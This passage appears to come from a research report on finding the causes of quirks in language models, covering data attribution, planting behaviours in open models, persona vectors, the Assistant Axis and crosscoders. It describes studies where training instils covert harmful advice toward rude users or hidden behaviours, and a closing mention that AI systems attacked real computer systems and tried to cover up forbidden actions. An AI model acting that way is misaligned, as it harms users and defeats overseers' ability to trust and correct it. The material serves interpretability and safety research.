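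OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, quoted in Mother Jones, bans mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can measure how well it suppresses the habit.

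OpenAI published no comparison between models trained with and without the Nerdy reward. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers, it would need four otherwise identical training runs: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone.

| | Creature-word examples kept | Creature-word examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | Original recipe | Effect of removing the examples |
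| **Nerdy reward removed** | Effect of removing the reward | OpenAI's fix |

OpenAI changed both things at once, so if a later model talks less about goblins, the cause could be either change or anything else new in that model. Even so, the habit probably came from OpenAI's own training, because it grew from one version to the next and OpenAI found a reward that favoured it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the reward contributed.

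### An outside test with ten answers per prompt

Just before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to reproduce the goblin habit over the API, with ten answers to each prompt from each of five models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers. When asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" all ten times. The article took these results as evidence against reward training as the cause, and slightly favoured a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

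Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and a tic can be very noticeable at a far lower rate. The questions were also unlikely to reveal the habit, because OpenAI's models mostly used goblins as metaphors, which don't fit in a one-word answer. Arena, a site where people compare chat models, had much more data and found the pattern in its own traffic, where no instruction discouraged the words.

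The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few raters loved goblins and that training had exaggerated their feedback. His guess was closer to OpenAI's account, although OpenAI blames a reward for a personality and doesn't mention such raters.

### Ranking 378,341 preference pairs

OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but few habits have such a marker. Data attribution is meant to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour without one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied it to OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model with public training data and checkpoints. After SFT, the model almost always refused harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, but after DPO it sometimes complied.

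The DPO data contained 378,341 preference pairs. To make the pairs, Ai2 collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and an answer picked at random from the rest became the rejected one.

Xiao and Aranguri searched these pairs in four steps:

1. They took a prompt that the SFT and DPO checkpoints answered differently. They ran both answers through the SFT checkpoint, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's. Averaging the results for 150 prompts gave a vector **v**<sub>b</sub> for the change in behaviour.
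2. They did the same for every preference pair *d*, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's to get **v**<sub>d</sub>.
3. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the behaviour.
4. They removed the highest-ranked pairs, or switched the preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

The cosine similarity is

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_b \cdot \mathbf{v}_d}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_b \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_d \rVert}$$

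A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. DPO trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, so training on a high-scoring pair should have pushed OLMo 2 towards the unwanted behaviour. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were plainly mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal.

The first three steps only identify possible causes, and the fourth tests them by changing the data and retraining the model. When trained on all the original data, the model gave harmful answers to 7.63% of the test requests. The table shows the rate after Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total.

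| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Pairs removed | Labels switched |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By gradients | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By a language model's ratings of toxicity | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| By activation differences | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the pairs chosen by activation differences cut the behaviour by about 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. Switching 30,000 random labels also cut the behaviour by 35%, perhaps because so many wrong labels weaken everything that DPO teaches. Scores on a mathematics test fell by several points after switching, whichever method chose the pairs. Compared with random changes of the same size, removing the chosen pairs left the behaviour 57% lower and switching their labels left it 67% lower, so these pairs caused much of the behaviour.

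Small differences between the methods mean less. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. The number of random pairs removed should hardly matter, so the spread probably reflects variation between training runs. The published confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts, not between runs. Noise could easily explain the gap between 2.86% and 3.61%, but probably not the gap between 2.86% and 6.67%. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, gradients and toxicity ratings both worked better than activation differences.

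They also looked at which models had written the preferred answers. Four models were over-represented among the top-ranked pairs, and removing all pairs from such models cut the behaviour by up to 85%. The harmful preferences came largely from particular source models, as with the Qwen answers in OLMo 3's data.

This is strong evidence of a training artifact, because it ties the behaviour to known examples in OLMo 2's training data. But it doesn't show that only OLMo 2 has the problem. Other developers also collect answers from many models and have a language model grade them, so they could make the same labelling mistakes and their models could behave the same way.

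### When attribution finds the wrong examples

Many attribution methods use gradients instead of activations. A training example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. If that gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for the behaviour, the example may have contributed to the behaviour.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) checks whether this works for RL, using a set of tests called BehaviorTrace built around a planted behaviour. Nautiyal trained a small Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten SFT examples introduced the link, and RL strengthened it by giving a bonus, early in training, to some answers containing "QZXBT". Nautiyal knew which answers had earned the bonus and could therefore check how many of them each method found.

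A random ranking would find about 9% of them, and the gradient methods found about 38% to 42%. But Nautiyal also ranked training steps by the size of their gradients, without using the behaviour. That ranking found 39% to 42%, or 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and beat the best gradient method in two of three training runs.

The reason is that in this kind of RL, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. If all the answers score the same, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. The bonus created differences in score, so the steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps at which the model learned something, but not the answers that taught it to say "QZXBT". Among the early steps at which the model learned anything, every method was close to chance.

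When Nautiyal then calculated a gradient for each answer separately, the gradients identified the behaviour no better than the probability the model assigned to each answer. By that point, 82% to 93% of the model's answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the results depended on the training run. In one run, the method ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With a fresh sample of answers from the same trained model, it did so 53% of the time, which is too close to chance to count.

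Retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier experiment with a very similar design, removing the answers that had received bonuses lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The bonuses therefore caused the behaviour, even though the gradient methods couldn't reliably identify which answers had received them.

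Retraining once is not enough. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. A developer who trained one model with a suspected reward and one without it could therefore see a 60-point gap by chance, even if the reward had no effect. The test needs several runs of each version, plus a control that removes something unrelated. Nautiyal tested only a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one planted word, so the sizes of these effects may differ in larger models.

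Attribution also gets harder when many examples teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, so the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught them.

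A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. Under the same change, another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents phrased like the test question but about a different function, and TRAK's success rate dropped to almost zero. A plain keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names made the right documents easy to match.

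Yu and colleagues traced the failures largely to dilution. Only a few words in a document state the fact, but the standard methods average over all of them. The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model predicts a word with probability *p*, the gradients of the usual loss and of an alternative based on log-odds are related by

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

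Once the model predicts a word with 99% confidence, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. So the better the model has learned a fact, the lower the method scores the words it learned the fact from. Switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised one method's success from 1% to 100% in a test with distractors. The change of loss also improved the rankings on a separate set of facts, which Yu and colleagues checked by retraining without the documents that TRAK ranked highest. Removing those documents lowered the model's accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the old loss and 40% when it used the new one.

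A search for the source of Claude's bedtime advice could run into all of these problems. The habit might come from thousands of conversations that each contain one caring sentence. The training text also includes many articles about sleep that never tell a reader to go to bed. If an attribution method ranked those articles highest, the result would seem to confirm Liphardt's theory about books on sleep, but the method might only have matched the topic.

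Redundancy also weakens retraining tests. If 5,000 conversations teach the habit, removing 50 of them will make little difference, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the conversations aren't the cause. Nautiyal points out that Blank and colleagues ran into this problem with sycophancy, which was spread so widely through the preference data that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data.

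### Planting a behaviour in a fresh model

Researchers can test whether suspected data is sufficient to produce a habit by training a model that lacks the habit on the same kind of data. People outside the company could train an open model on conversations that show concern for users but never mention sleep, then check whether it starts telling people to go to bed. They would also need a control model trained on the same number of neutral conversations, since almost any further training changes a model somewhat.

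Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, ran a test of this kind on ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew on a psychotherapy theory that one core belief about oneself shapes many reactions. For each of six beliefs, such as being incapable or being lovable, they generated about 343 short reactions to everyday events like a late bus. The reactions rarely named the belief. They then trained each model on the reactions for one belief at a time.

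Wu and colleagues tested the models with a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question offered six replies, one per belief, and the team counted the reply with the highest probability under the model as its choice. The main results cover questions about things the models were not trained to produce, such as ways to cope with a problem or explanations of why an event had happened. Before training, models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training on a belief raised its share by 14 to 24 percentage points in all ten models.

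For three of the models, the control was training on neutral replies to the same events. This raised the choice of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, as much as the effect under study. Without this control, the researchers would have credited the "worthy" reactions with a change that neutral ones also produce. Models trained on "worthy" reactions still chose "worthy" more often than those trained on neutral replies, by another 5 to 17 points. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaire simply resembled the training text, and found a shift of 15 points even in the third of questions with the least advantage in similarity.

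The training also changed behaviour it did not target. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. A developer who noticed this habit and searched the training data for "I don't know" would miss the cause, because the data contained no factual questions.

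When Wu and colleagues described the belief in the prompt instead of training it in, untrained models showed the same behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to tell whether training or a prompt produced it.

Models can also pick up habits from fiction. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In some, the adviser is helpful until the other person becomes insulting, then gives subtly harmful advice. The trained model then talked with another language model, which played a user who asked for advice on everyday matters and either stayed polite or became rude.

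| Training | Harmful advice to a rude user | Harmful advice to a polite user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0% |
| 6,000 harmless stories | 0.9% | 0% |
| 5,900 harmless stories and 100 with harmful advice | 16% | 0% |

Training on the harmless stories about advisers did not produce the change, so the 100 other stories must have caused it. Kimi-K2.6 showed the same pattern, but it sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without training on those 100 stories. In the cases the researchers read, the model seemed to take the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and gave in.

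In a second experiment, the stories only hinted at what the adviser liked. The adviser helped well with spreadsheets, but the narrator described body language that suggested pleasure or reluctance. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories in which the adviser seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, and 16% after stories suggesting dislike. The untrained model chose it 36% of the time, so the neutral stories had an effect here too.

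The effect of a story also depends on its characters. *Story Imprinting* gave helpful characters one quirk, such as suddenly talking about bees, and dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The trained model showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn than the other. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the model favoured the dismissive characters' quirk instead. In otherwise identical kinds of story, GPT-4.1 adopted quirks from characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters linked to other universities.

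This makes failed planting tests harder to interpret. Suppose stories about gentle, attentive people taught Claude to give bedtime advice. An open model with a brisk manner might resemble those people less and so learn little from the same stories. The test would then fail even though the stories were enough to produce the behaviour in Claude. It is safer to try planting the behaviour in several models, including one whose usual manner is close to the original model's.

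### Habits that need two kinds of training

Sometimes a habit develops only if a model goes through both of two training stages. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Behavioral Couplings* with invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The researchers first trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text. They then trained the same models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style.

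| Training | How often the other behaviour appeared |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Questions and answers only | 0% |
| Documents, then questions and answers | 23% to 93% |

The range covers three characters and two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The test used ten questions per behaviour with ten answers each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with 0% is clear. To check whether any further training would bring out the hidden behaviour, Hahm and colleagues also trained Qwen on similar behaviours that the documents did not describe, such as talking like a teacher instead of a rubber duck. The hidden behaviour then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% after training on the behaviour in the documents.

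Comparing checkpoints would mislead an investigator here. The model discourages friendships in 0% of answers after training on the documents and starts only after the rubber-duck training, so the investigator would blame harmless examples about science. Removing those examples and retraining would seem to confirm this, because the habit would disappear, but removing the documents instead would also make it disappear. The two causes interact, as a prompt and a model's training do when the prompt works only on that model.

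The documents don't even have to mention the two behaviours together. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. The figures for the other two sets of characters were 71% and 100%. An attribution method that scores each document separately could easily miss a connection that spans more than one document.

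ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins could have a similar origin. Programmers have long joked about gremlins in their machines, and a reader of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted an early Unix manual that describes a gnome in the system. If the model had learned from such writing that playful, nerdy people talk about small creatures, rewarding a nerdy manner could also make it mention them more often. OpenAI's audit suggests that the reward gave higher scores to answers with these words, but the habit might have grown even without that preference. OpenAI could test this by rerunning RL with the same Nerdy reward and excluding every answer that contains a creature word. If the model still mentioned goblins more often after this training, the link between nerdiness and goblins was already in the model.

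### Possible causes and actual causes

A successful planting test shows that some data can cause a habit, but not that such data caused the habit in the original model, which may never have been trained on anything similar.

Suppose researchers test whether caring conversations caused Claude's habit of giving bedtime advice by training an open model on such conversations, and the model starts giving the advice too. To use invented figures, this result might have a 90% chance if caring conversations caused the habit and a 60% chance if something else did, since kind models may give this advice for many reasons. The result would then favour the caring-conversations explanation by only 1.5 to 1. If the model had not given the advice, the evidence would have been stronger, at 4 to 1 against that explanation, because the chances of that outcome were 10% and 40%. If training on novels in which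 people send each other to bed also produced the advice, the first result would count for even less.

The amount and timing of the data also matter. In *Story Imprinting*, 100 stories out of 6,000 were enough, but these stories were the last thing the model learned before the test. In a real training run, the same 100 stories might be a tiny part of the pre-training text, followed by months of other training. Wu and colleagues also trained on each set of reactions up to eight times, and the effect was only 44% to 88% as large when they tested the models in a different role. A planting test is more convincing if it uses about the same share of suspect data as the original training, at the same stage, and follows it with similar later training.

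Removing a habit doesn't identify its cause either, as the DPO repair of Gemma showed. The evidence is much stronger when a developer removes only the suspect data from the original training set and repeats the training. Xiao and Aranguri could do this because OLMo 2's data were public.

Anthropic could do the same for Claude's bedtime advice, but it would probably not retrain its largest model several times to study a minor quirk. It could repeat only the stage at which the habit appeared, or use a smaller model with the same data. Repeating one stage would not test earlier causes, such as the documents about Ducky. A smaller model may lack an ability the habit depends on, so the habit could be missing from every version, whatever data Anthropic removed.

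## What internal representations can and cannot show

Investigators can look inside a finished model instead of retraining it. Suppose Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in Claude's activations that appears whenever Claude is about to tell someone to go to bed. The pattern might be part of how Claude produces the advice, but it wouldn't show where the habit came from. The pattern could have formed in pre-training or post-training, the app's prompt could be triggering it, and other companies' models might contain it too.

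### A trait as a direction

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, and researchers treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A trait corresponds to a direction in this space if the activations move in that direction as the trait gets stronger, whatever the text is about.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a typical recipe for finding such a direction. For a trait such as compliance, it pairs eight instructions that ask for the trait and eight that ask for its opposite with 15 questions. The direction is the difference between the two average activations:

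$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h} \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h} \mid \text{no trait})$$

Suppose a network has only three activations. Their averages are (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) in replies that advise rest and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) in replies that don't. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (0.8, 0, 0.3). Its second number is 0 because that activation has the same average in both groups. A new reply with activations (0.5, 0.7, 0.25) lies exactly halfway between the two averages along this direction, even though its second activation is much higher than in either average.

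The position of **h** along the direction is its projection, **h**·**v̂**, where **v̂** is **v** scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, and ablation removes their projection:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

If steering along a direction makes a model advise rest when it otherwise wouldn't, the direction is sufficient to produce the advice in that setting, and it is necessary if ablating it stops the advice. Both tests need a control with a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model's output. The method for finding the direction can also pick up the wrong difference. If most replies that advise rest come from late-night chats, it may find a direction for night-time, so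 the conversations with and without the trait should match in everything else.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) identified vectors in a model's activations for personality traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors to the model's activations produced the matching behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation could all strengthen or weaken the same vectors.

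A developer can use persona vectors to notice that training is changing a model's character. But prompts also shift a model's activations along these vectors, so a strong reading does not show whether training or the prompt is responsible. If Claude's activations in the app lay far along a "caring" vector, the prompt's passage about wellbeing might be the cause. Measuring the activations again with an empty prompt would test this.

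*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. The vectors were informative across pre-training checkpoints and in later post-training stages, so they did not originate in post-training. But the study focused on cases where steering increased the trait, so it gives little idea of how often the method fails.

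### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a gamer and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each. Lu and colleagues discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role.

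They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as reviewers and consultants at the other, and each model's ordinary answers lay close to the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction, calculated as the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average of the role vectors.

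The order of the roles along the main direction was very similar in the three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. The second direction matched well between Qwen and Llama (0.89) but less well with Gemma (below 0.61). On the third, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of only 0.56, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to theirs. Studying Gemma alone would not have shown which of its directions were unusual. Some agreement was likely, though, because the models received the same role prompts and questions, and any model that can play both a ghost and a consultant will write very differently in the two roles.

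Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant end of the axis, it replied that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style.

Lu and colleagues also used the chat models' axis to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led to completions that described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to come partly from kinds of people in the pre-training text, with post-training adding associations such as being an AI. The researchers also found nearly the same main directions in Gemma's base model, but this is weaker evidence because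 they gave it text that the chat version had written.

To study how models change during conversations, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each type of topic. The tested models' activations stayed near the Assistant end during help with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of three other models played the user, so one developer's private data is an unlikely explanation. A hidden prompt can't explain the result either, because the tested models had no system prompt.

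The content of the user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77), but not how far the model had moved since its previous reply (0.10). "Drift" may therefore be slightly misleading, since the models seem to have responded mostly to what the user had just written. But what the user writes also depends on the earlier conversation, so the history still matters indirectly.

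Models further from the Assistant end gave more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but the character also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, and models playing demons gave more harmful answers. To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection *τ*:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}} - \tau,\ 0)$$

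If the projection is 3 and *τ* is 5, the formula adds 2**v̂**, and if the projection is already above 5, it adds nothing. In Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on ability tests. The team used these same measures to choose the best of many settings, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. Like the DPO repair of Gemma, this fix does not identify the cause of the behaviour.

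### The persona selection account

Marks and colleagues use the Assistant Axis as evidence for a broader account, the persona selection model, in which a network learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this account, each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the answer in that example.

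This could explain why training a model to put security flaws into code can also lead it to say it wants to harm people. The code contains nothing about harming anyone, but a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same answers don't have this effect when the user in the training prompts explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then following instructions. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

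On this account, Claude could give bedtime advice without any post-training example about sleep. If Anthropic rewards attentive, caring answers, the network may predict that an attentive, caring character would also tell a tired person to go to bed. The link between caring people and bedtime advice would come from pre-training, so this would be a shared-practice explanation if other companies also reward attentive, caring answers.

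Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. The network might only simulate characters, with any goals belonging to those characters, or it might have goals of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. Between these extremes, post-training might build a simple mechanism for switching between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim.

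One experiment suggests that chat models are no longer pure predictors of text. It used a user's message that offered one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed how the network continues the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

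Marks and colleagues also warn that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find the ones from pre-training. Their account is also hard to refute, because they treat human-like behaviour as evidence for it but attribute strange mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the network's limited ability to portray a character.

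### Comparing a base model with its chat version

If post-training mostly selects a character, it should add few new concepts to the network. Researchers can check this by comparing the activations of a base model and its chat version on the same text. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a dictionary of concepts for both models at once. Concept *j* has one strength *f*ⱼ(*x*) on text *x*, but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder approximates the activations as

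$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The usual method labels a concept "chat-only" if the length of its base direction is near zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these labels are wrong. The usual crosscoder training penalises the length of both the base and chat directions. Suppose a concept about rest is strong in the chat model and faint in the base model. Keeping a short base direction may increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error, so the crosscoder shrinks it to zero. The concept then looks as if chat training created it. The same error occurs if the crosscoder represents the base model's version with a different combination of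 concepts.

To find false labels, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of the chat direction best fits each model's activations, and took the ratio:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In Gemma 2 2B, the usual method labelled 3,176 concepts chat-only, but most of them failed more detailed versions of this check. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active concepts and does not penalise length, and most of its chat-only labels passed.

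The genuine chat-only concepts included refusals, false statements by the user and questions about the model itself. One concept activated at a strength of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" About 40% of the concepts were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

Even when a concept is correctly labelled "chat-only", the method can't tell whether chat training created it or an older concept has become active in new situations. The label also doesn't show that the concept is specific to Google's models. Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, so their chat models may well have similar refusal concepts.

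### Planted behaviours are easier to find

Tests of such tools on models with planted behaviours can be too easy, as Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They examined 33 models further trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word. They compared each model's activations with the original model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The average difference often revealed the subject. In one model trained on false baking facts, it translated into words such as "culinary".

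An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The likely reason is overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can predict the documents better by always leaning towards that subject. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker, though in some models it also weakened the planted beliefs. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

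Someone testing a search method before using it on Claude could train an open model on thousands of chats about bedtime and easily find the habit in its activations. The same search might find nothing in Claude, because bedtime advice would be a tiny part of much broader training.

### Representations that do not control behaviour

A model can also represent a distinction that has little effect on its choices. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, but fewer after they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to find a direction for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. The direction also separated paper outcomes from settled ones in new prompts, including some that another model wrote.

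They then steered Gemma along the direction while it answered 648 questions about how much to bet or how much risk to take. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale of 1 to 1,000, whichever way they steered. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite steering should have had opposite effects.

Without the steering test, the direction might have looked important, because an increase of one standard deviation in the projection went with a bet about 84 francs larger. After Walsh and Barkett accounted for differences between the prompts, such as their subject and the amount of money, the increase in the bet fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

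The experiment tested only one direction, added at one layer and one token position. A similar direction also had little effect when Gemma was asked directly whether an outcome was settled, raising the share of "realised" answers from 14% to 20%. The intervention may therefore have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to reveal what the representation does. About a quarter of the comparisons were unusable because answers did not follow the required format.

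Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a clearer example, though it describes the work as preliminary. Two features about the colour green were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned numerical colour codes. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

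The researchers collected ten groups of similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which one in each group would change the answer. Given the usual descriptions of the features, it averaged 0.45 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Information about which later features they affect improved the average to 0.36. The texts that activate a feature are therefore a poor guide to what it does. For example, Claude could have one feature for text about sleep and another for telling someone to sleep, and only the second might matter for the habit.

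### Searching other models

Any model that can write about sleep probably represents it internally. Finding a sleep direction in Claude is therefore about equally likely under all four explanations, which gives a likelihood ratio near 1. The direction becomes evidence of an artifact only if investigators search the base model and other companies' models in the same way and find no similar direction.

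| Where the direction appears | What this suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat version only | Claude's post-training created it or made it much stronger | Which data or reward did so |
| Claude's base and chat versions, but no other company's models | Claude's pre-training text | Why post-training did not remove it |
| Several companies' chat models, but not their base models | Similar post-training, or learning from each other's answers | Which of the two |
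| All the base and chat models | Common text or general ability | Why only Claude gives the advice |

Investigators can't simply copy a direction from one company's model to another's. For example, a direction from Qwen2.5 7B, which has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, doesn't fit Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096. Investigators have to find the direction separately in each model, using the same method and prompts, and then compare which texts activate the directions and what steering with them does. Copying often works between a base model and its own chat version, as it did for Lu and colleagues.

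Failing to find a direction is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a direction that the standard recipe could not extract but that was recovered using a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model. A search needs a positive control, such as a trait the model is known to have, and preferably a second method.

If all the models have the direction but only Claude tells people to go to bed, the difference must lie in how the models use it. Claude's activations may lie further along it in late-night chats, which investigators could check by measuring every model on the same conversations. The direction may also have a stronger effect on Claude's later layers, in which case steering each model by a comparable amount should produce more advice from Claude. Or the other models may have learned to suppress the advice,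 as Gemma's post-training suppressed much of its ability to detect injected concepts.

Steering one model also can't explain the same behaviour in other models. Berg and colleagues steered only Llama, so their result does not show that similar features affect claims of consciousness in Claude or GPT models.

### Interpretability in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

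One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what was in the model's activations when it acted, or which parts of the context influenced it. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached a decision.

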